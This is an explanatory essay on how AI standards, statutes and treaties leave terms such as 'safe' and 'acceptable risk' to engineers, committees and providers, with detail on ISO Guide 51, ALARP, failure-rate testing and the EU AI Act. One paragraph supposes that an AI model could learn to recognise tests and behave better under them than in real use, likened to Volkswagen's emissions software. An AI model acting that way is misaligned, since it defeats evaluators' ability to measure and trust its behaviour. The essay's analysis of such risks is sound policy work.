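# How AI safety standards and treaties define "safe", "beneficial" and "scientific evaluation", and who decides when they do not

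## What a governing term is and how a text can settle it

A governing term is a word or phrase in a rule whose meaning determines whether someone may do something. In a rule against careless driving, the governing term is "careless". In standards, laws and draft treaties on artificial intelligence, governing terms include "safe", "beneficial" and "scientific evaluation". Many drafters have left these terms undefined, defined them in equally vague words, or let a regulator, court or committee decide what they mean, so what a developer may build depends on who interprets the terms and how.

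Suppose a clause said that "only safe and beneficial systems may be trained." Most people would agree with it, but nobody could apply it as written. If a company wanted to train a system that finds new drugs, an official would first have to decide which risks count and how much risk is still safe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, describes how one group set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. The system produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The official would therefore also have to decide whether a system must be safe in every use or only in its intended use. To judge whether the system is beneficial, the official would have to decide whether new drugs count as a benefit if few patients can afford them.

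Because the clause governs training, the official has to judge a system that does not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues want any legal definition to let a developer work out, before development starts, whether the rule covers the planned model. They also concede that in 2023 nobody had a rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous.

### Which texts bind whom

How much an undefined word matters depends on the kind of text it appears in. A technical standard is a document in which a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets out how to make, test or manage something. Companies follow it by choice unless a law, a regulator or a contract obliges them to. A statute binds the people and companies under a legislature's jurisdiction, and courts enforce it. For this purpose, the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that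 applies directly in every member state, works like a statute.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that join it. It usually affects companies through the domestic laws that states pass to implement it. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas count the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024, as the first binding instruments on AI, but note that the convention makes exceptions for private actors, national security and activities before deployment. A treaty with those exceptions would have little effect on the invented clause, since training comes before deployment.

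The Council of Europe's text is a framework convention, which matters for open words because states first agree on objectives and broad duties, such as taking "measures" or "steps", and fill in the detail later through further agreements called protocols. The broad duties bind from the day the convention enters into force, even though they are vague. Some conventions set detailed duties on some matters and leave others to protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, as Villalobos and Maas note, contains detailed duties on transport but leaves liability to a later protocol.

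An annex is a part of a statute or treaty that holds details, typically lists and numbers. It normally binds as firmly as the main text but is often easier to amend, so it suits anything likely to go out of date. Voluntary commitments, at the other end of the scale from binding law, are declarations by governments, such as those from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and promises by companies about their own conduct. Vague wording matters least in these commitments, because the party that made the promise usually also judges whether it has kept it.

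### Vague, ambiguous, contested, open-textured

People who complain that a word like "safe" is "too vague" may have any of four different troubles in mind.

Vagueness proper is the lack of a sharp boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* uses the example of worn tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. Repeating that step often enough implies that no tyre is ever bald, which is false. The phrase "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", on which Anderljung and colleagues base their definition of a frontier model, is vague in the same way. They offer clear cases, such as a model that lets a non-expert design and make a new biological weapon, but admit that they do not know where the line is. If making the weapon takes a hundred steps, a model that can coach a novice through all of them is dangerous in this respect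 and one that can coach him through none is not, but no single step seems to make the difference.

Lawmakers usually prescribe a tread depth or use an abstract standard such as "careless", rather than writing a word like "bald" into a statute. "Careless" covers conduct too varied for any one measurement, and a judge applying it has to form a view of what drivers owe to other people. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin concluded that such abstract terms are not vague, because they were never meant to draw a line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the stronger argument that even an excellent theory of careful driving will not separate one tyre in the series from the next. "Safe" and "beneficial" are more like "careless" than "bald". Whoever applies them has to work out what the word is meant to protect and then still choose where to draw the line.

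An ambiguous word, by contrast, has two or more distinct meanings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses the term. Suppose a statute exempts "open-source" models. Anderljung and colleagues apply the word to any model that its developer makes freely available online, even under a licence that restricts its use. Many computer scientists would not call a model with such a licence open-source. The same release is therefore exempt on one reading and regulated on the other, with nothing in between. A one-sentence definition in the statute would settle which reading applies.

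No such sentence is available where people disagree about the value at stake. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) observed that people who dispute whether a picture was painted in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, while people who dispute whether it is a work of art don't agree on what "work of art" means. His invented example is a championship without points or judges, which belongs to whichever team plays the game best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction or swerve, and each team's supporters call it the true champion because they rank these qualities differently.

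Gallie set out four conditions for such a concept. It must express approval of some achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity, and the achievement must be able to change with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. The concept is essentially contested if it also meets a fifth condition, that each party knows the others use the word differently and has some appreciation of their criteria. Gallie thought no argument would resolve such a dispute, though respectable arguments keep it going.

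"Fair" is an example from AI. An employer and a critic may understand each other and still disagree about whether a hiring system is fair. The employer may call it fair because it gives every applicant the same test, while the critic may call it unfair because it picks far fewer applicants from one group.

Gallie foresaw the objection that the parties might be confusing two different concepts. He replied that they contest a single concept if their rival uses all descend from an exemplar whose authority everyone accepts, as the teams in his example all imitate one admired way of playing. This test is hard to apply to "beneficial" because there is no agreed exemplar of a beneficial AI system, so some quarrels over the word may well concern different things.

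Open texture concerns cases that the drafters did not foresee. In the English case of *Garner v Burr* (1951), courts disagreed over even the plain word "vehicle". Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court ruled that it was one for the purposes of the Act, which among other things protected road surfaces. Technical terms in AI quickly run into the same problem. Anderljung and colleagues remarked in 2023 that "large language model" was already going out of date, since several of the leading ones could handle images. If a rule about language models had been written a few years before, a regulator would have been unsure whether it covered them.

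The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the phrase "open texture" into legal theory. He took it from Friedrich Waismann, who used it to mean the potential vagueness of words in extreme, hypothetical circumstances. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, argues that readers have underestimated the difference between the two men. He reads Hart as mainly making a policy argument that officials ought to apply rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion. If Bix is right, open texture is partly something a drafter may want.

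Vagueness, ambiguity, contested meanings and unforeseen cases need different remedies. A number can fix vagueness and a definition can fix ambiguity, but neither will reconcile people who want different things from the word. Only someone with the power to decide an unforeseen case when it arises can settle it. Writers on AI sometimes group these problems together. *Metis AI* (2026), for instance, uses "normative open texture" to cover norms that are vague, evolving or essentially contested. The grouping is understandable, because one word can have several of these problems at once. Gallie thought that a contested concept starts out ambiguous and stays vague.

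### Five ways of handling a term

A drafter can define the term in words, replace it with a number, list examples, name someone to decide, or say nothing. Each option would affect the invented clause as follows.

| Way of handling the term | How the clause might continue | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Define it in words | "'Safe' means free of unacceptable risk; 'beneficial' means doing more good than harm." | How much risk is acceptable, to whom, and how to weigh good against harm |
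| Replace it with a number | "A system counts as safe if its training takes fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations." | Whether small systems really are safe; what number could stand for "beneficial" |
| List examples | "Systems for weather forecasting, translation and medical imaging count as safe and beneficial." | Everything off the list, and a translation system that can also write malicious software |
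| Name someone to decide | "The Agency shall determine which systems are safe and beneficial." | Who sits on the Agency, what test it applies, and who can overrule it |
| Say nothing | The clause stands as it is. | All of it, beginning with the developer's own view |

Defining a term in words is often a weak remedy, because the words of the definition may need defining too. Engineering standards, for example, define safety by the risk that people will tolerate. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives more examples in the glossary to its Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which it updated with new guidance in October 2025. The glossary explains fairness partly as the absence of "unjust discrimination", so readers have to decide what is unjust before they can apply it. It also gives three definitions of "risk": a measure combining the probability of an event with the size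 of its consequences, the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the chance of harm. A note adds that the consequences can be positive. A company that reduces "risk" in the first sense could therefore be doing something quite different from one that reduces the chance of harm.

Anderljung and colleagues list lawyers' criteria for a good definition. It should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable to non-experts, easy to apply, and flexible enough to remain useful as technology advances. They found no definition of frontier AI that fully met these criteria, which is unsurprising because more precise definitions tend to be less flexible.

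Numbers are the most precise way to settle a term. When Parliament set value added tax at 20 per cent, it left the tax collector nothing to interpret, and a speed limit is nearly as precise. But nobody can measure the safety of AI the way a radar gun measures speed. Drafters therefore use a proxy threshold, a measurable quantity such as the computing power used for training, and hope that it rises and falls with the danger.

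If a text defines a term with a list, readers at least know whether the term covers the listed items. Anderljung and colleagues consider letting an expert regulator list dangerous capabilities and revise the list as technology and society change. They warn that the list may be too rigid to keep up with AI, or that the regulator may keep adding to it until it stifles development. A legislature could restrain the regulator by prescribing factors to weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm, but Anderljung and colleagues expect those estimates to be very hard to make and bitterly disputed.

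A text that names someone to decide what a term means does not settle the term itself. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have governed "high impact systems" but left later regulations to determine which systems those were. Legal scholars objected, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists the missing definitions among the reasons the bill stalled and finally failed. Leaving terms open is nonetheless an old and respectable technique. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators deliberately write "reasonable" or "fair" into a law to give courts discretion to judge case by case. The Canadian bill differed in that the discretion covered the scope of the whole Act, so a company could not tell from the text whether it had any duties.

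Texts leave their governing terms undefined more often than one might expect. The Australian glossary has fifty entries but none for "safe", "safety" or "beneficial", although the standard it belongs to has "safety" in its title. Drafters can have good reasons to leave a word undefined. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), legislators who disagree can each vote for the meaning they prefer, and an open word can adapt to circumstances that nobody foresaw. The paper also describes the difficulties this later creates for the people who have to interpret and enforce the rule.

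When drafters leave a term undefined, someone else decides what it means. Under a statute, the developer decides first, then perhaps an agency, and finally a court. Under a voluntary standard, whoever adopts it decides. Under a treaty without a tribunal or an expert body, each state interprets the term for itself. Domestic law also limits how unclear a text can be, which treaties mostly do not. Under the American void-for-vagueness doctrine, a court can strike down a law too unclear to guide the people it binds or to keep officials from enforcing it arbitrarily.

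## "Safe" as tolerable risk in engineering standards

The usual engineering definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), the current edition of Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for the committees that write standards.

Three linked definitions explain that phrase. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". "Acceptable" and "tolerable" are synonyms here, and "acceptable" risk plays the same role in the EU AI Act.

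Under these definitions, the same knife is safe in a kitchen and unsafe in a nursery. An engineer can estimate how likely the knife is to cut someone, and how badly, by studying knives and the people who handle them, but can't determine that way how much risk people should accept. Guide 51's procedure for making a product safe is to identify the users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, find the hazards, estimate the risk, and keep reducing it until it is tolerable. Someone has to decide what level of risk is tolerable before the procedure can end.

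ISO/IEC list four things that can determine the level of tolerable risk, but don't rank them: society's current values, a balance between perfect safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and factors such as cost effectiveness. If the public would accept no deaths from driverless taxis, and the cheapest way to achieve that is to have no driverless taxis, a committee can't use the list to choose between preventing every death and having the taxis.

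ISO/IEC's later technical report on AI in safety-related systems, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), repeats the definition of safety but ties tolerable risk to "the current state of the art" instead of society's values. The change matters because engineers know the state of the art but have no special knowledge of what society values. If every medical chatbot on the market gave dangerous advice once in 1,000 conversations, that rate might be tolerable by the state of the art and still appal most patients. The report uses the phrase in a general overview, so it may be loose drafting rather than a change of policy.

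Guide 51 also leaves open who assesses the risk. A standards committee can assess the risk from specific, known hazards itself, or leave the assessment to whoever uses the standard, typically the manufacturer. For AI, the manufacturer will often have to do it, because committees know little about the hazards. According to the 2024 report, mature standards for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly) do not yet cover AI, and some forbid its use.

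### Why standards writers should avoid the word "safe"

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety but encourages drafters to use the word less. *Safety aspects* (1999), the previous edition, advised against "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives because they add no useful information and readers are likely to take them as a guarantee. The 2014 edition advises against the adjectives only when they add nothing. Both editions recommend naming the objective instead, as in "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". The 2014 edition also replaces "safe floor-covering" with "slip resistant floor-covering".

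A drafter who took this advice would delete "safe" from the clause "only safe and beneficial systems may be trained" and state what the systems must not do. The new clause might forbid training a system that gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent. It would be much longer, and an inspector could test at least part of it, but it would cover only the dangers the drafter had thought of.

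Guide 51 has the same weakness. Its section on the word "safe" explains it as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", which leaves out unrecognised hazards and unlikely harms. This is hard to reconcile with the formal definition, under which an unlikely harm can be intolerable if it is severe enough. The omission matters little for ladders, whose hazards are well known after thousands of years of use, but unrecognised hazards could account for most of the risk from a new AI system.

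An entry in the IEC vocabulary is more explicit about what the definition leaves out. It covers only systems that store electrical energy, such as large batteries, and defines their safety by the usual formula. A note adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case". Another note classes a storage system as being in either a safe state or an unsafe one. An inspector can therefore give a yes-or-no verdict, but only after someone has decided what risk is intolerable for that particular battery.

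### Absolute and relative safety

Outside engineering, many people use "safe" to mean that nothing bad will happen. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, compared rules for self-driving vehicles from the United Nations, the EU, Germany and the United Kingdom. They call a notion of safety absolute if it assumes no risk remains, and relative if it includes a criterion for how much risk is acceptable. The 1999 edition of Guide 51 used a relative notion, stating that "There can be no absolute safety".

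If "safe" meant free of all risk, no car could be allowed on the road. German rules for autonomous vehicles come close to this standard. The authorities must revoke a permit if hazards to life and limb "cannot be ruled out", and such hazards never can be. Another clause of the same regulation requires only that the vehicle not significantly endanger people beyond the general risk typical of local traffic. An annex requires tests suitable for showing that the vehicle is safer than vehicles with human drivers. A manufacturer whose cars crashed exactly as often as cars with human drivers would satisfy the clause on local traffic but fall short of the annex, and it would risk losing its permit because hazards remain. Nolte and colleagues expect that courts may have to resolve these inconsistencies.

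The other rules set only relative standards. Under the UN and EU regulations, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than it would be with a competent and careful human driver. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires vehicles to travel to "an acceptably safe standard". A minister writes the principles that determine this standard, and they must require vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is probably a higher bar than the German clause on local traffic, because ordinary traffic includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Nolte and colleagues prefer the British Act among the four, partly because it lets engineers accept some risk in exchange for mobility, although it defines neither safety nor risk.

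A regulator who applies this relative notion of safety may approve a car knowing that it will kill some people. Engineers are used to this, but a politician who has promised "safe AI" may not have told voters that a "safe" system can still cause deaths.

### Limits, practicability and comparison

Regulators have developed several methods for setting the tolerable level of risk, the most direct of which is a numerical limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from two industries. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year (one plant running for one year) is "unacceptable", and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

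The British approach grew out of a political argument about the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who reported on the public inquiry in 1986, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE (1988) did so and revised them in 1992. ISO and IEC expect the tolerable level to need review as technology makes improvements affordable. British nuclear regulators do revisit their principles, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's new edition of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a draft for consultation.

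The two nuclear figures differ by a factor of 100, and a plant whose risk falls between them is tolerable only if its operator makes that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In British practice this means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose a plant carries a risk of one death in 100,000 years of operation, and a new valve would halve it. Over 40 years the valve would prevent 0.0002 deaths on average. If the valve costs £1 million, that is £5 billion per death prevented, and the operator has a good case for leaving it out. If a change to the inspection routine would reduce the risk by the same amount for £100, that is £500,000 per death prevented, and the operator would find it hard to justify refusing.

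ALARP therefore requires a judgment about how much to spend on saving a life, which, like the choice of the number, is not an engineering matter. The two methods are also used together. ONR combines the duty to take all reasonably practicable measures with a rule that no individual may bear an unacceptable risk. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, a safety report for a new reactor design, treats meeting the numerical targets as one part of showing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. On that view, a plant can meet its targets and still need improvement.

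A third method compares the new system with an existing one instead of setting an absolute figure. European transport regulators call it GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new signalling system must not carry more risk than the state of the art it replaces. Developers of frontier models reason in a similar way when they count only marginal risk. The word "overall" allows a new system to be worse for some people if it is better in total. GAMAB also requires a predecessor, which is hard to identify for some AI systems.

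The methods can give different results for the same machine. Suppose radiologists miss one tumour in 100 and an AI system misses one in 200. The system fails a limit of one in 1,000. It passes GAMAB, even if it misses more tumours of some rare kind than the radiologists do. Whether it passes ALARP depends on whether its maker could reduce the misses further at a reasonable cost. The definition of safety does not specify which method a hospital should use.

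### How many trials it takes to prove a small number

Once somebody has chosen a limit δ, the highest acceptable failure rate, somebody else has to show that the system meets it. If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers who want 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below δ need enough trials, *n*, that a system failing at rate δ would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time. This means (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − δ). When δ is small, ln(1 − δ) is very nearly −δ, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so testers need about 3/δ trials without a failure.

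To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion they need about 3 billion. If each trial is an hour of flight, that would take 10,000 aircraft flying day and night 34 years. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/δ trials to about 4.7/δ, where δ is the failure limit, and testers who want 99 per cent confidence need 4.6/δ even with no failures. The choice between 95 and 99 per cent is also a decision about how much risk of passing a bad system to accept.

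Aircraft makers mostly use calculation to show that the chance of a failure is one in a billion per hour. If three separate control channels each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance of all three failing in the same hour is one in a billion. This method does not carry over well to neural networks, because three copies of one network will misread the same strange image in the same way, so the extra copies add almost no protection.

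Even 3 billion trials without a failure are weak evidence of safety if the test cases differ from real use. Suppose 99 per cent of the questions people put to a chatbot are ordinary and it never answers them harmfully, but the other 1 per cent come from people in crisis and it answers one in ten of those harmfully. Its true failure rate is one in 1,000. Testers who asked only ordinary questions could run 30,000 of them without a failure and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Testing more ordinary questions would increase their confidence without revealing the error.

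The differences need not be large. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier work, co-written by Perl, which found that leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes in form. Testers cannot fix this just by rewording one question 3,000 times, because the trials would not be independent. A model that handles the topic well would pass nearly all of them, and the results would not show how it handles other topics.

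The problem is worse when a system can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned on the full emission controls for it. The laboratory measured the cars correctly, but they polluted far more on the road. An AI model could learn in training to distinguish tests from real use, without anyone having programmed it to. The calculation would then give an upper limit on how often the model fails in tests, but not on how often it fails in use, however many trials were run.

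### Letting the public set the number and engineers check it

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to put this kind of reasoning at the centre of AI regulation. They say that none of the major frameworks puts a number on acceptable risk or provides a way to verify one. Under their proposal, a "competent authority", drawing on public deliberation, would set a maximum failure rate, δ, and an input domain, ε, which is the range of variation in glare, noise or phrasing within which the system must keep working. The developer would then have to show statistically that the failure rate within ε does not exceed δ.

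The developer's main tool, RoMA, starts from one input that the network classifies correctly, such as a picture of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies, runs them through the network, and records for each the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the tool uses the curve to calculate how often the network's confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error to get an upper bound. The system passes if this bound is no higher than δ.

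The bell curve lets the method estimate how likely failures are even when they are too rare to observe. Someone who has measured 1,000 men can similarly estimate how many men are taller than 2.2 metres without having met one. But the estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape far out in the tail, where there is almost no data.

Levy and Perl report two checks of RoMA against exact counts. On small collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, it came within 1 per cent of the true figure. For a language model with single-character typing errors, it estimated robustness of 94.44 per cent where the true value was 94.61, and 93.94 per cent where it was 93.84. That is impressive for judging whether a system is right about 94 per cent of the time. But these checks are no evidence that the method works at the failure rates aviation demands, because an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than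 a million times as large as one in a billion.

The margin of error is a bigger obstacle. gRoMA takes it from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from the true average. In its standard form, a margin *t* at confidence 1 − α requires ln(1/α)/(2*t*²) samples. Levy and Perl note that a developer can use it to calculate the sample size for δ = 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence, but they do not give the figure. It is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, since the margin alone must not exceed δ. Simply counting failures would take 4.6 billion. They acknowledge that Hoeffding's bounds are very conservative and may fail systems that are good enough, but at one in a billion the method as described would fail every system.

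Levy and Perl's case study, an automatic emergency brake, illustrates the procedure but doesn't report a measured failure rate. It is more useful as a test of the division of labour. Levy and Perl insist that the developer must not choose δ, and for the brake they borrow aviation's one in a billion themselves, which is reasonable in an illustration. They then divide that total among glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. Somebody has to estimate those weights, and a developer who assumes half as much glare halves glare's contribution to the total risk.

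The division between what the public decides and what engineers decide is weakest for ε, which Levy and Perl say regulators need developers' help to define. When scores do not follow a bell curve, as often happens when language models are tested with typing errors, one proposed remedy is to redefine ε until they do, for example by replacing words with synonyms instead of altering characters. An authority might then ask for a system that copes with typing errors and receive a certificate for one that copes with synonyms. The certificate would have to record the difference, but the engineers would still have changed the public's requirement to suit their tool.

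Someone also has to define failure. This is easy for an automatic braking system, which either detects the pedestrian or does not. If a chatbot declines to discuss suicide with a distressed teenager, one expert may count that as a failure and another as a success, so the measured failure rate depends on who is judging. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks and any input outside ε.

Even so, the proposal would improve on a bare promise that a system is safe. If δ and ε were published in advance, an outsider could repeat the test and prove the certificate wrong. The value judgement would also be on record, so people could object to it. Levy and Perl leave open how the public should arrive at δ, and they say no major jurisdiction has tried. A regulator who adopted the scheme would also have to give the public a say in ε, the weights and the definition of failure, because a developer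 who controls those can make almost any δ easy to meet.

### Carrying the definition over to AI

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024), Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, tries to apply the engineering notion of safety to AI with as few changes as possible. He defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which is close to Guide 51's wording. His additions are mostly in how he interprets "use", "harm" and "unacceptable".

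He takes "use" to mean the algorithm in its technical, physical and social setting. A diagnostic model might be safe in a hospital where doctors have time to check its advice but unsafe in one that bought it to make up for a staff shortage. A law that certifies only the model would not distinguish between these two cases.

Habli counts discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions as harms, along with injury and damage. Many people who worry about AI will welcome this broader definition, but it makes risk much harder to calculate. Insurers can put a figure on a broken leg, but there is no agreed unit for damage to a democracy, and without one it is unclear what "probability combined with severity" would mean. Habli regards risk as a social construct rather than a measurable quantity, and he wants developers to make their case in structured written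 arguments that others can examine.

He also reports that safety engineers traditionally treat malicious harm as a matter of security. Applied strictly, this division would leave much of what governments fear from advanced AI outside the definition of safety. The drug-discovery system that a group set to look for toxic molecules worked exactly as its users wanted, so its developer could correctly have called it safe in the traditional sense. A drafter who borrows the engineering definition therefore has to say whether it covers deliberate misuse. Guide 51's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" does not settle this, because it means misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and people can disagree about whether a terrorist's behaviour is readily predictable.

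Habli asks to whom a risk is "unacceptable", and given what other considerations. He considers acceptability a social question that the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should help answer. This is easier when a system has a known purpose. Passengers, drivers and pedestrians can debate the risks of a self-driving bus because they know what it is for and who could get hurt. Habli observes that developers of general-purpose AI often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, and that the businesses deploying it often cannot see enough of the model or its data to estimate the risk themselves. Under Guide 51, tolerable risk depends on "a given context", which a developer who sells one model for every context has not specified.

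## How the EU AI Act leaves "acceptable" risk to others

The EU AI Act applies the engineering idea of safety to products that can deprive people of a job or a loan as well as injure them. Article 3 defines risk much as ISO and IEC do, by the probability and severity of harm. The Act's most detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement (Annex III) and AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (Annex I). Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

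Article 9 requires the provider to identify the system's risks, reduce them and assess what remains. Paragraph 5, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires measures that leave a residual risk which "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must first design out risks as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot eliminate, and then inform and if necessary train the people who will use the system. The Act does not specify who judges the remaining risk or what level is acceptable, so a provider can take all these steps and still not know whether the risk is low enough.

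Paragraph 3 limits the article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or technical information. Read literally, the paragraph does not require a provider to ask whether a grave risk is acceptable if nobody knows how to reduce it. A court might well reject that reading, since the question matters most for those risks.

The wording was in dispute before the Act passed. The Commission's original proposal required providers to ensure that "any" residual risk was acceptable. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called this unworkable and supported European Parliament amendments that would have added reasonableness and a cost-benefit comparison. Legislators replaced "any" with "relevant", but paragraph 5 still contains no test of reasonableness or cost. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading such a test into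 it, based on the legal principles of precaution and proportionality and the British ALARP rule. A judge could use that proposal as a starting point, but providers don't have to adopt it.

### From the legislators to a committee and back to the provider

The legislators expected technical standards to fill the gap. Since 1985 the EU has written much of its product law as broad "essential requirements" and left the detail to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, to write the standards. They gave the job to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021.

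According to a guide by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023, updated 2025), experts in working groups then draft the standard. The national standards bodies comment on the draft during the enquiry stage and later vote on the revised text. If they approve it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act and its own request. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities and courts presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

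Pouget and colleagues suggest that a standard on Article 9 should specify to whom a risk must be "acceptable". It could also describe who should sit on the team that makes the judgement and when the team should consult the people affected. They doubt that it could set a numerical limit. In food safety, experts can set a maximum lead content in parts per million, and a laboratory can then test a sample without having to judge how much lead is acceptable. The AI Act covers a much wider range of products, and few of them have been on the market long enough for anyone to know what a safe limit would be.

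The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, supports their doubt. JTC 21 sent out a version for comment in May, published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Under its scope clause, providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft makes the provider's management responsible for the policy for setting those criteria. According to the introduction, the provider is also expected to evaluate the residual risk.

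The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something. Such data can show how often a system wrongly rejects qualified applicants, but not what error rate is too high.

The draft states, in a note to its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, that such misuse can be intentional, a point ISO and IEC's guide left in doubt. A provider therefore can't dismiss a risk just because someone would have to abuse the system on purpose, though it may still argue that the abuse was unforeseeable.

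The legislators left the standards system to define "acceptable", and the committee has so far left that decision to the provider. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, the provider will have a method for making the decision and a legal presumption in its favour.

### Late standards and a later law

The committee missed its first deadline of 30 April 2025. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), JTC 21 finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. According to the *AI Risk Management* (2026) page of DIN, the German standards institute, Germans could comment until 11 November 2026 if they had the text, which DIN was selling from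 €173.40.

The first standard that the Commission cited under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's article on that subject. In late 2026 a provider could therefore obtain a presumption that its quality management complied with the Act, but not that its system's residual risk was acceptable.

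The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and its recitals give the late standards as one reason. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products under Annex I. These dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. If CEN and CENELEC publish the risk-management standard on the listed date, the Commission will have eight months to assess and cite it before the first duties apply. If they miss the date, providers will have to judge without an official method whether a risk is acceptable.

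The Omnibus also adjusted a transitional rule for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. These systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, although special rules apply to systems for public authorities. A provider who is unsure whether its system's risk is acceptable therefore has a reason to sell the system before the duties begin and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

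### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from the models' advanced capabilities. The Act sets no acceptable level for these risks either. Until there is a harmonised standard, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

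Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, and companies choose whether to sign it. Under its safety and security chapter, each signatory defines its own criteria for acceptable risk. For every systemic risk it identifies, the company normally sets tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, justifies that approach, and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests and for changes in the model. It may go ahead with developing or releasing the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

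Suppose two companies test how much their models help novices plan a biological attack, and both models raise the novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. One company starts its top risk tier at 30 points and the other at 10. The first may release its model but the second may not, although the danger is the same. Each company has followed the procedure if it can justify its tier. The thresholds companies have chosen in practice are in their published safety frameworks.

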